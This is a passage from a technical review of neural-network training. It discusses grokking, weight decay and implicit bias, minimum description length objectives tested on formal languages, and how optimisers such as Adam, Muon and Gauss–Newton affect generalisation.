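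Near the critical size, the two mechanisms should be about equally strong, which could produce partial generalisation. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with partial generalisation, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%. This is weaker support for the theory, which allowed partial generalisation but did not require it. Varma and colleagues also suspect that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

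The critical size depended on where training started. A network trained from random weights on about 2,000 examples reached about 70% test accuracy. Networks that started with the rule kept about the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept.

This dependence on the starting weights is also the most direct evidence that training from random weights missed a better minimum. On reduced training sets, networks that started with the rule always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, although the paper does not make clear whether the reported loss includes the weight penalty.

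### Large starting weights

A delay of the same kind can occur in a model too simple to contain competing mechanisms. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) trains a linear model with three weights on a single example, in which all three inputs are 1 and the label is 3. The true weights are (1, 1, 1). Suppose the weights start at (5, 1, 0), with a step size of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.001:

1. After 16 steps, the prediction is within 0.01 of the label, and the weights are near (4, 0, −1), the exact fit closest to the start. The expected squared error on standard normal inputs is 3² + 1² + 2² = 14.
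2. Weight decay then removes what is left of the starting weights, by 0.01% per step, while the training example holds their sum near 3.
3. After about 36,000 steps, the weights are close to (1, 1, 1) and the error is about 0.01.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove in *To Grok Grokking* that over-parameterised linear regression with weight decay can memorise first and generalise much later, and that suitable settings can lengthen or remove the delay.

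Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had proposed a similar explanation for neural networks. If the starting weights are too large, training quickly finds a nearby fit that generalises badly. Weight decay must then shrink the norm from its starting value, w₀, to the range around w_c in which solutions generalise. This takes about

ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

steps, where γ is the share of the weights that decay removes at each step. Halving the norm takes about 690 steps when γ is 0.001 and 6,900 when it is 0.0001.

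They used this idea to produce grokking on ordinary data. A network trained on 1,000 film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size, fitted the training data within 100 steps but began to generalise only around step 1,000. Small training sets and enlarged starting weights also delayed generalisation on handwritten digits and on the properties of molecules. In modular addition, they instead held the weight norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value, which almost eliminated the delay.

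The predicted timing has held up fairly well. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports 293 runs in which the delay was inversely proportional to both the learning rate and the weight decay, and grew with the logarithm of the norm ratio. However, the paper's formula was off by 35% on average in its predictions. Squared norms were 7.5 to 28.5 times as large after memorising as after grokking.

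The weight norm alone can't explain grokking, as Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, because in many networks rescaling all the weights doesn't change any of the classifications.

They propose that the implicit bias changes during training. When the starting weights are multiplied by a large number α, a tiny change in their direction changes the outputs a great deal. The network can then fit the data while its internal features stay almost fixed, much like a linear model. Weight decay shrinks the weights roughly as αe^(−λt), where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. At around

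t = (1/λ) × log α

the weights have become too small for this to work, and the network has to change its features. It then moves towards a solution with a small norm. Lyu and colleagues prove that the switch is sharp when α is very large.

They tested this on a 97 × 97 multiplication table, training on 5% of the entries. The early solution fills every unseen entry with zero, while the late one recovers the table. Training fitted the known entries in about ten steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million. The formula gives about 230,000 steps for their settings, which is roughly right for a result that holds in the limit of large α.

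This theory fits the idea of an optimisation shortfall. Gradient descent with very small steps can only lower the training objective, so later solutions are always better optimised than earlier ones. Whether they also generalise better depends on the problem. Lyu and colleagues constructed a classification task that suits the early bias instead of the late one, and test accuracy reached 100% early on, then fell to nearly 50% as training continued.

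### Grokking without weight decay

None of these accounts directly explains the million-step division run, which had no weight decay. Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent has an implicit bias that also favours efficient mechanisms, but more slowly.

Networks often fail to grok without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to rounding errors. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.00000004 to 1 gives exactly 1. A wrong answer whose logit is 17 below the correct one adds about that fraction of the correct answer's contribution to the total, so it can be lost to rounding. If this happens to all the wrong answers, the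 computed loss is exactly zero and the correct logit receives no further gradient.

Logits become this large because enlarging them is an easy way to lower the loss. Prieto and colleagues found that once the network got every training answer right, updates to the output layer mostly scaled up its existing weights. The rounding errors may then stop training before the network learns the rule.

To test this, they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive logits. Networks trained without weight decay on 40% of the addition table modulo 113 then grokked, and their weight norm rose substantially as they did. With the ordinary softmax, they had stayed at chance accuracy on held-out sums. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay and with rising norms.

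These results refute the claim that weights must shrink for a network to grok. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the rule is more efficient than memorisation, because efficiency is measured by the size of the logits relative to the weight norm. A network whose weights grow can still become more efficient if its logits grow faster. Without weight decay, any solution in these networks that gets every training answer right can, in exact arithmetic, bring the objective arbitrarily close to zero by enlarging its weights. Memorising and rule-following solutions therefore approach the same objective value, so the difference between them comes from implicit bias and, where rounding stops training, from numerical failure.

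Grokking therefore probably has more than one cause, and similar learning curves can have different explanations. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) makes a similar point with a solvable model in which the starting weights, signal strength, regularisation and amount of data jointly set the delay.

### Shortening the delay

If enlarging the weights wastes training time, preventing it should help. Prieto and colleagues remove the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. For weights of (3, 4) and a gradient of (5, 5), that part is (4.2, 5.6), so the update uses only the remaining (0.8, −0.6). On subtraction modulo 113, SGD with this change reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no memorising phase. Ordinary SGD with weight decay eventually reached a lower loss, so the method that generalised quickly optimised the loss less.

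Changing the architecture can also remove the delay before generalisation. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), limiting the size of a transformer's internal representations or making it attend equally to every input removed the delay on modular addition and multiplication. But the size limit did not remove the delay on a task where input order matters, which suggests that such changes help by building in knowledge of the task.

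Most recent work compares optimisers, usually AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, and Muon, which evens out the size of each update across directions. Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, found that Muon needed a third fewer passes through the data on a set of small arithmetic and logic tasks. They gave both optimisers equivalent weight decay but report no tuning of the learning rates. Two 2026 replications, Wang's *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* and *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, mostly agree, with one exception:

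| Comparison | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Tveit and colleagues, all tasks, mean | 153 passes | 103 passes |
| Wang, addition, mean | 2,388 steps | 1,750 steps |
| Wang, subtraction, mean | 5,850 steps | 8,925 steps |
| *Post-Grokking Collapse*, five seeds, median | 8,300 steps | 5,400 steps |

In *Post-Grokking Collapse*, Muon and AdamW both fitted the training set within 200 to 800 steps, so Muon shortened the delay between memorising and generalising rather than the memorising phase. Wang attributes Muon's slowness on subtraction to an extra scaling factor, because a version without it was about as fast as AdamW on subtraction and faster on addition.

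Tuning can matter as much as the choice of optimiser. Wang found no speed advantage for Muon on addition when the learning rate was 0.003 instead of 0.001. Truong and colleagues concluded that grokking requires an optimiser such as AdamW, because SGD failed completely at the same settings. But when *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimiser, plain SGD grokked modular addition at a median of 800 steps, within the range of Adam and Muon. SGD's best settings included a much higher learning rate and much weaker weight decay.

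Most of these studies record the first time test accuracy passes a threshold, even if it later falls back. Wang also measured when accuracy passed 95% for good. A simplified version of Muon was the fastest to reach the threshold, at 1,395 steps, but did not stay above it until step 3,800, later than standard Muon. Standard Muon can also be unstable. In *Post-Grokking Collapse*, its accuracy on subtraction fell below 95% at 18 later checks, once to 1.52%, while AdamW's never did.

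A faster optimiser can also find the same rule as a slower one. Sager and Vilimelis Aceituno (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, compared several ways of calculating and applying weight updates in networks trained on modular addition. With every method that led to grokking, the network learned the same kind of cosine-based algorithm. The share of neurons that carried it ranged from 60% to 99%, though training and test accuracy were similar.

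## When the correct solution is not the optimum of the training objective

In the grokking experiments, weight decay often helped because the general rule needed smaller weights than memorising did. On other tasks, a wrong solution may have a better objective value than the correct one. Researchers can check this if they know a correct solution, by comparing its objective value with the values that training reaches. They can do this for simple formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, because they can write down the weights of a correct network by hand.

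### A network that counts

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) used strings of n a's followed by n b's, such as aabb. They drew n at random, with a 0.7^k chance that n was at least k. The network reads one symbol at a time and gives a probability for each possible next symbol, including the end of the string. After the first b, only one next symbol is correct at each step.

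Their network is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which carries a list of numbers, its memory, from one symbol to the next. At each step it updates every number c in the list:

c ← f × c + i × g

The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and g lies between −1 and 1. In the hand-built network, offsets of 127 hold both gates at 1, to within rounding. Weights of 127 and −127 set g to +1 for an a and −1 for a b, so one memory number equals the number of a's minus the number of b's read so far. On aabb, this count runs 1, 2, 1, 0. The other two memory numbers, together with a third gate, indicate whether the network is at the start, among the a's or among the b's. Among the b's, the output layer predicts another b while the count is positive and the end of the string when it reaches zero, which is correct for every n.

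The gates need to be very close to 1 because small leaks build up. With a forget gate of 0.999 and everything else exact, the final count, which should be 0, would be −0.02 for n = 5, −0.4 for n = 21 and −5 for n = 73.

Whether this LSTM is over-parameterised depends on how we count examples. It has 108 weights, 96 in the memory cell and 12 in the output layer. The training set in the main comparison had 950 strings, but many were repeats. The longest had n = 21, so at most 22 were distinct, about a fifth of the number of weights. No network could fit the data exactly in any case, because after three a's some training strings continue with another a and others with a b. The experiment therefore tests the objective precisely, but it is only a loose example of over-parameterisation.

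### What training found instead

Lan and colleagues trained 3,360 LSTMs of the same size, varying the amount of data, the starting weights, the penalty, early stopping and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They selected the network with the lowest loss on validation strings with n from 22 to 71. That network was trained with early stopping but no penalty.

On test strings with n from 1 to 1,500, this network got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right. It first failed at n = 73, where it predicted the end of the string one b too early. One of its memory values had become a rough counter, which drifted slightly below zero by the end of the string, much as it would with a leaky gate.

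| | Built network | Best trained network | Best trained without early stopping or a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 100% | 77.3% | 65.0% |
| Training loss | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| With absolute-weight penalty, strength 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| With squared-weight penalty, strength 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| Description length, in bits | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

The last three rows give the lowest score that Lan and colleagues found on a grid of points around each network. Description length, explained below, is the only objective in the table that ranks the built network first.

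The tie in training loss is unsurprising, because only about one random string in 200 billion has n of 73 or more. A slightly leaky counter and an exact one would therefore have almost the same loss on both the training data and held-out strings drawn the same way. The 77.3% measures how well the network extends the rule to much longer strings, which is a harder test than held-out loss. Judged by training loss alone, the best trained network is a case of implicit bias.

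Training without early stopping gave a lower training loss but a worse network, which looks like objective mismatch. Some mismatch is unavoidable with random data. For example, the correct probability of an empty string is 0.3, but if 300 of the 950 training strings were empty, a probability of 0.316 would fit them better. However, a network could match the sample's frequencies and still count exactly, so the lower loss alone doesn't explain why the counting got worse.

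High accuracy can also be misleading. A network that always predicted another b, and never the end of the string, would score 99.87%, because each string has only one end. The best point near the built network under the squared penalty had exactly that accuracy at all three strengths tested, so it was probably useless for recognising the language.

### Would weaker penalties or smaller weights have helped?

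The penalties were very strong. At the weakest setting, 0.1, the absolute-weight penalty on the built network was about 700 times its training loss. But a weaker penalty would not have changed the ranking, because the two networks' training losses agree to within about 0.001, while the absolute weights sum to roughly 2,500 in the built network and 160 in the other. The built network could have the lower penalised loss only if its training loss were slightly lower than the other's and the penalty strength were below about 0.0000004.

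A better objection is that the built network's weights are larger than necessary. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a gate rounds to exactly 1 once its weighted total reaches about 18, so 18 could replace 127 throughout. That would cut the sum of absolute weights to about 440, still well above 160. Another design might need less. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect network might be the optimum of a penalised objective somewhere they did not search.

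### Measuring a network in bits

Description length replaces the weight penalty with the number of bits needed to write the network down. The full objective is

bits to describe the network + bits to describe the data using the network

Encoding a symbol takes log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the network gives it, so the second term is the total training loss in bits. Minimising the sum is called the minimum description length principle. Memorising a chance pattern in the sample reduces the sum only if it shortens the encoded data by more bits than it adds to the description of the network.

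Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and encode it as one bit for the sign, followed by codes for the numerator and the denominator. The code for a whole number is as many 1s as the number has binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is 1110101. The leading 1s show where the number ends. The weight 2/5 takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits.

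Counting the bits needed to encode a weight can rank weights in the opposite order from a size penalty. A weight of 127 takes 19 bits, while 0.837, written as 837/1000, takes 43. Bit counting is meant to capture the large amount of information that a small number can hold in its later digits, which a size penalty does not measure.

The built network's advantage of almost 2,000 bits is weaker evidence than it looks. Its designers chose round weights, and picked 127 over 128 because 127 has a shorter code. The trained network's weights came from gradient descent and were rounded only to fractions with denominators up to 1,000. Coarser rounding might shorten its description considerably without changing its behaviour much.

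The search around the built network has a similar problem. It covered a 51 × 51 grid of points along two random directions in a 108-dimensional space. Almost any random step turns round weights into complicated fractions, so a wrong network with round weights would probably also have looked like a minimum.

### Six languages

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) ran a more demanding test using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. The algorithm could add or remove parts of a network as well as change weights. The starting population included a correct network, so the search could keep it, simplify it or replace it with one that scored better on the objective.

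The experiments compared four objectives on six languages: strings with equal numbers of a's and b's; strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's; balanced brackets of one type (Dyck-1); balanced brackets of two types (Dyck-2); nested additions such as ((1+1)+1); and a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

Each cell below gives the percentage by which the selected network's loss is above or below that of the true probabilities, first on the training data and then on the test data. A negative training figure means that the network fitted the training data better than the true probabilities do.

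| Language | Description length | Absolute weights | Squared weights | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's and b's | −0.2 / 0.1 | −2.2 / 0.2 | −1.1 / 11.4 | −2.8 / 13.0 |
| a's, b's and c's | 0.0 / 0.0 | −0.1 / 0.1 | −0.5 / 3.2 | −1.6 / 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.0 / 0.1 | −3.6 / 7.5 | −4.2 / 10.7 | −2.5 / 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 0.4 / 2.0 | −5.3 / 16.1 | −5.9 / 21.3 | −6.1 / 12.5 |
| Additions | 0.0 / −0.4 | −1.6 / 1.0 | −0.8 / 1.4 | −4.0 / 7.0 |
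| English fragment | 0.0 / 2.0 | −1.0 / 12.6 | −1.3 / 21.0 | −4.0 / 39.4 |

In all 18 results where the training objective left out description length, the network had a lower loss than the true probabilities on the training data and a higher loss on the test data. Abudy and colleagues weighted the test strings by their true probabilities, so very long strings hardly counted, and the objective mismatch appears in held-out loss itself. The networks were also small. The largest one selected for strings of a's and b's took 600 bits to encode, enough for a few dozen weights, and the training set had 500 strings.

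The size of the test deviations depends partly on an arbitrary choice. Sixteen of the 18 networks gave zero probability to a symbol that did occur, which makes the loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with 10⁻¹⁰, so every such error adds about 33 bits to the loss. The 13.0% in the first row is about 0.38 bits per string, or roughly one such error in every 90 strings.

These results also address the objection about large weights. The absolute weights of the correct network for a's and b's add up to only 7, yet the networks selected under each penalty had both a lower training loss and a smaller penalty. A network with both advantages scores better on the objective at any penalty strength. Under the squared penalty, a network with both advantages over the correct one was found for all six languages, either in this search or in a second one that changed only the weights. Some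 other correct network could still have smaller weights.

Fixing the architecture made the choice of objective less important for simple counting. In the second search, no test deviation exceeded 1.3% for the first three languages. For a's and b's, the squared penalty did as well as description length: both gave a deviation of 0.1%. But on the English fragment, the deviation was 0.8% with description length, 12.7% with the absolute penalty and over 38% with the other two objectives.

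Minimising description length did not always select the correct network either. With too few examples, the shortest description can leave out part of the rule. For Dyck-2, the selected network took 327 bits to encode, compared with 579 for the correct one. Its test loss was 2.0% above the optimum, but it needed only about 9 more bits for the training data. At that rate, the correct network would have the shorter total description only with more than about 14,000 training strings. The network selected for the English fragment also gave zero probability to a symbol that occurred.

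### Gradient descent from a correct start

Most networks learn by gradient descent, not by random changes, and its implicit bias might keep a network at a correct solution even when the objective is poor. Abudy and colleagues tested this by starting gradient descent at correct weights. If the correct solution were a minimum of the objective, training should stay there or move to something equally good. They could run this test on three languages, using Adam for 1,000 passes through the data. They could not use description length, because it jumps as weights change and gives gradient descent no usable slope.

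| Test loss above optimum | Start | No penalty | Absolute weights | Squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Test loss rose in every run. The runs without a penalty are the clearest evidence of mismatch, because their training loss fell in all three languages while their test loss rose, though only by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The penalised runs are harder to interpret because their penalty strength was 1, and a weaker penalty might have done less damage. In five of the six, the training loss rose, so training gave up some fit for slightly smaller weights. Each result comes from a single random seed.

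The same runs confirm the weakness of measuring a network's description length by writing its weights as fractions. Training without a penalty lengthened the description of the network for a's and b's from 274 bits to 5,524 but hardly changed its test loss. The weights had moved slightly off round values, and the increase comes much more from the extra digits needed to write them than from any change in the rule the network follows.

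### From description length to held-out error

For a network that takes L bits to describe and has N training examples, the ceiling that Wilson restates becomes

error on new examples ≤ training error + √[ (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N ]

with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof starts with a single network chosen before anyone sees the data. The chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2Nt²). To cover every network at once, we give each a share of the allowed failure probability δ, equal to 2^(−L) × δ. These shares add up to at most δ, because in this kind of code no network's description is the beginning of another's. Setting e^(−2Nt²) equal to a network's share and solving for t gives the square root.

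In the genetic search, the correct network for a's and b's took 139 bits, and the one selected without a penalty took 430. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound allows an excess error of about 0.22 for 139 bits and 0.39 for 430. With the 500 strings that Abudy and colleagues used, the figures are 0.32 and 0.55.

The two ceilings are in the same order as the test results, but both are far too high to explain them. The bound applies only to errors between 0 and 1, such as the share of strings a network gets wrong, so it doesn't cover the usual training loss, which has no upper limit. It also assumes that new strings come from the same distribution as the training strings, so it gives no guarantee for n = 1,500.

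A small weight penalty can correspond to a short description when weights have limited precision. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies networks that apply the same block repeatedly and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step. No weight can then store extra information in its later digits, and the smallest weight penalty depends mainly on how many weights are non-zero. Describing a network with W non-zero weights mostly means listing their positions, which takes about log₂ W bits each. Musat proves that the smallest penalty for computing a function approaches K/log₂ K, in suitable units, where K is the length of the shortest program for that function.

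This weakens the general argument against weight penalties but doesn't overturn the results on formal languages. The theorem holds in the limit of very long programs, whereas counting needs only a very short program. The theorem also concerns only the global optimum, and Musat's preliminary analysis suggests that the link does not extend to the full range of likely weights.

Nobody can calculate the shortest description for large networks, so Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimate it from training in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They split the training data into 40 blocks, train on the first few, record the loss on the next block, add that block to the training data and repeat. They then subtract the final network's training loss from the sum of the recorded losses and call the result the regret. Across 540 image networks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the regret and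 the generalisation gap was 0.92.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the regret adds up losses on examples the network had not yet seen and subtracts a training loss, which makes it close to an average of earlier generalisation gaps. Yang and colleagues also derive a bound from the regret, but for deterministic training it never rules out a test error of 100%. The bound includes a term for specifying how the pooled examples were split into training and test sets, and that term alone is large enough to allow every test example to be wrong.

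### A better objective can be harder to optimise

Changing the objective helps only if training can find its optimum. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, minimised description length with a genetic search over 125,000 networks, starting from random ones. For strings of n a's followed by n b's, the search found a network with a single counting unit, and they proved that this network is correct for every n, apart from a negligible error in the probabilities. But on Dyck-2, with 20,000 training strings, the search ended at 148,497 bits and failed to find a correct, hand-built network that had a better score of 147,804 bits.

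The same problem arises with gradient descent. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) designed a version of description length that changes smoothly with the weights, so that ordinary optimisers can minimise it. It gives each weight a range of likely values instead of an exact one, and a network takes fewer bits to describe if its weights cluster around a few shared values. The researchers trained transformers to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s, then tested them on longer strings.

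| Start and objective | Bits for the network | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ordinary training loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random, description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Hand-set, description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would give about 50%. Training from a random start with the new objective did barely better than with the ordinary one. The hand-set solution shows that a far better value was attainable, so the cause here is that the optimisation failed to reach it. In a simpler network with the same difficulty, Shaw and colleagues found that training had merged the shared values into one broad cluster, whereas the hand-set solution kept several narrow ones.

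## Whether a stronger optimiser finds a better solution

An optimiser is the rule that turns the slope of the training objective into a change in the weights. A stronger optimiser lowers the objective faster or further, which helps if the problem is that training hasn't lowered it enough. But switching optimisers also changes the implicit bias of training, so the new solution can do worse on new data even if its objective value is the same or lower.

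### Turning a gradient into a step

The gradient contains one slope of the objective for each weight, so the slopes for a single layer form a matrix G with the same shape as the layer's weight matrix. Suppose a layer has four weights and G has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The table shows what three optimisers subtract from the weights at their first step, where s is the step size.

| Optimiser | Rule | Step for this gradient |
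|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | s × G | s × rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
| Adam | s × m/√v, for each weight | s × rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) |
| Muon | s × UVᵀ | s × rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of its recent slopes and v of their squares, and moves the weight in proportion to m/√v. At the first step, this ratio is the slope divided by its own size, so every weight moves by the same amount. Later, weights whose slopes keep changing sign move less.

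Muon treats the layer as a whole. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength (G = USVᵀ). Here, one pattern has rows (½, ½) and (½, ½) and a strength of 3, and the other has rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½) and a strength of 1. Muon sets both strengths to 1 and adds the patterns up, so the weaker pattern counts as much as the stronger one, whereas Adam's step in this example omits it entirely. In practice, Muon first averages recent gradients and uses an approximation to the decomposition that needs little compute.

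Gauss–Newton also uses information about how each prediction depends on the weights. Let e contain the slope of the loss with respect to each prediction in the batch. For half the squared error, this is the prediction minus the label. Let J contain the slope of each prediction with respect to each weight. The ordinary gradient is Jᵀe, and the Gauss–Newton update is

w ← w − s × J⁺e

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. If there are more weights than predictions, J⁺e is normally the smallest change in the weights that changes the predictions by e, as far as the slopes can tell. In a linear model with squared error, a step with s = 1 therefore fits the whole batch exactly. The same step equals the gradient multiplied by (JᵀJ)⁺, and a matrix that multiplies the gradient in this way is called a preconditioner.

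### Which solutions each optimiser favours

Because a classifier that fits its training data can go on enlarging its weights, what matters at the end of training is their relative sizes, and optimisers differ in where these settle. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, relate the end point to this problem:

minimise ‖w‖ subject to yᵢ × f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

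where f is the network's output and each label yᵢ is +1 or −1. The constraint requires every answer to be right by a fixed amount, and the optimiser determines how to measure the size ‖w‖.

| Optimiser | Measure of size | Value for a layer with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Square root of the sum of squared weights | 3.16 |
| Adam | Largest absolute weight | 2 |
| Muon | Largest pattern strength in any layer | 3 |

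The theorem assumes that there are two classes and that multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the output by α^L for some fixed L. Skip connections generally break this second property. The output must also change smoothly with the weights, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks unless they meet a further condition. Training must consist of infinitesimal steps, with a learning rate that decays fast enough (faster than 1/√t when L = 2) but not so fast that the total distance is limited. Gronich and Vardi also assume that the relative sizes of the weights converge and that every training example stays correctly classified by a margin that does not shrink to zero. For Adam, they leave out the small constant that prevents division by zero. Even then, the end point only satisfies the conditions for a local optimum of the problem, so it need not be the smallest solution.

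They tested the prediction by training small networks to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as odd or even until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent achieved the largest margin under its own measure, Muon under its own, and Adam and a related sign-based method under the largest-weight measure. ReLU networks showed the same pattern, although they seemed to violate the extra condition. The experiment confirms that optimisers tend towards different solutions, but comparing margins doesn't show which solution predicts better. As the three-weight example showed, no tendency of this kind can be best for every problem.

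The theorem does not cover Gauss–Newton. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, each Gauss–Newton step is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, as in gradient descent. If Gauss–Newton fits the training data exactly, it therefore reaches the same minimum-norm solution as gradient descent and differs only in speed.

### When a preconditioner helps

A preconditioner can change the final solution if it contains information that the training inputs do not. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amari and colleagues, who studied this in 2020, favoured preconditioning for noisy labels and plain gradient descent for clean ones.

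A model with two weights and one training example shows why. Suppose the two inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 0.01 on new data. The training input is (1, 0.1) and its label is 1. Gradient descent from zero ends at about (0.990, 0.099). Multiplying each gradient component by the inverse of its input's variance (1 for the first, 100 for the second) keeps the weights proportional to (1, 10), so training ends at (0.5, 5) instead. Of all the weights that fit the example exactly, these have the smallest average squared prediction on new inputs, w₁² + 0.01w₂².

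| Origin of the label | Error with gradient descent | Error with the preconditioner |
|---|---|---|
| True weights (1, 0), no noise | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| True weights (0, 10), no noise | 1.96 | 0.50 |
| True weights (0, 0), label is pure noise | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Whether the preconditioner helps depends on where the signal lies as well as on the noise. If the label is pure noise, every non-zero prediction on new data is an error, so the preconditioned solution is the best possible exact fit. If the label comes from the high-variance input, gradient descent is almost perfect and the preconditioner moves half of the signal to the wrong place. If the label is clean but comes from the low-variance input, the preconditioner does better than gradient descent.

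### Gauss–Newton overfits each batch

Exact Gauss–Newton steps usually take too much computation for large networks, because J has a row for every prediction and a column for every weight. Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues avoided most of this computation in *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* (2024) by using reversible networks, whose layers can run backwards from output to input. Their method replaces the pseudoinverse, but when steps are very small, the training loss follows the same course as it would with the pseudoinverse.

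The CIFAR-10 network had 147 million trainable weights. With batches of 1,024 images and ten outputs per image, there were 10,240 outputs to correct at each step, and about 14,000 weights for each output. When the training set was only 1,024 images, all used at every step, Gauss–Newton converged much faster than Adam or SGD.

On all of CIFAR-10, with batches of 1,024, Gauss–Newton started well but stopped reducing the training loss after about 50 passes through the data. Adam reached lower training and test losses, and SGD eventually overtook Gauss–Newton too. In a run of 1,000 passes, the Gauss–Newton training loss tended to rise after pass 150.

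To find out why, Buffelli and colleagues measured the loss on each batch just before and after the step calculated from it. Early in training, Gauss–Newton cut this loss far more than Adam or SGD did, and some difference remained for 80 passes, well after progress on the full training set had stopped. Each Gauss–Newton step fitted its own batch closely but did little to reduce the loss on other images.

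A linear model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), with labels 1 and 0. The exact fit is (1, −10), and a Gauss–Newton step on both examples reaches it immediately. With one example per batch, training goes as follows:

1. The step on the first example moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which fits that example exactly.
2. The second example now has a prediction of 1 instead of 0. The smallest correction moves the weights to about (0.01, −0.10).
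3. The second example now fits exactly, but the prediction for the first has fallen to 0.01, so its error is back to 99% of what it was at the start.

Each pass removes only 1% of the remaining error, so it takes over 460 passes to bring the first example's error below 0.01. The step on one example contains no information about which directions affect the other example's error. This shows how Gauss–Newton can lose its advantage in small batches, but the linear model still converges, so a complete stall must have some further cause.

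Buffelli and colleagues suggest that the network failed to learn new features. Its internal representations changed little during training, whereas Adam changed them substantially. This can't fully explain the stall either, because SGD also left the representations almost unchanged yet reached a lower training loss.

Switching optimisers halfway gave a clearer result. When Gauss–Newton took over after 50 passes of Adam, it stalled at a higher loss than Adam reached by continuing. When Adam took over from Gauss–Newton, it kept improving, so the problem was the steps Gauss–Newton took rather than the weights it had found. Smaller learning rates and weight decay did not solve it.

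In the batch experiments, Gauss–Newton had higher training loss as well as higher test loss, so its higher test loss came from poorer optimisation. A method can optimise each batch better and still do worse on the overall objective. Despite the paper's title, these runs therefore do not show that a better-optimised solution generalises worse.

Remembering earlier batches is one possible remedy. Cayci (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*, analyses a version that multiplies the gradient by the inverse of

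H = α × (sum of JᵀJ over all batches so far) + λI

where I is the identity matrix. The last term, called damping, limits the step in directions that the batches say little about. In the two-example model, with α and the step size both at 1 and λ at 0.00001, a single pass brings both errors down to about 0.001.

This works so well because J never changes in a linear model. In a neural network, J changes as the weights move, so information from old batches goes out of date. Cayci proves guarantees for wide networks whose weights stay near their starting values, where J changes little. The upper bound on the generalisation gap is lower when the smallest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix stays large during training, and λ controls a trade-off between training speed and generalisation. These results show that Gauss–Newton need not generalise badly, but they don't predict how it compares with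 Adam on a real task.

### Muon learns everything at once

Muon has become a standard optimiser for training language models, including DeepSeek-V4. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, argue that its speed has a drawback. Muon learns all the structure in the data at the same time, whereas gradient descent learns the strongest structure first.

The theory concerns a network with two linear layers that starts from very small weights. Its task is to learn a matrix made of separate patterns with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on. If σ is the strength that the network has learned for a pattern whose true strength is s, gradient descent with very small steps follows

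rate of change of σ = 2σ × (s − σ)

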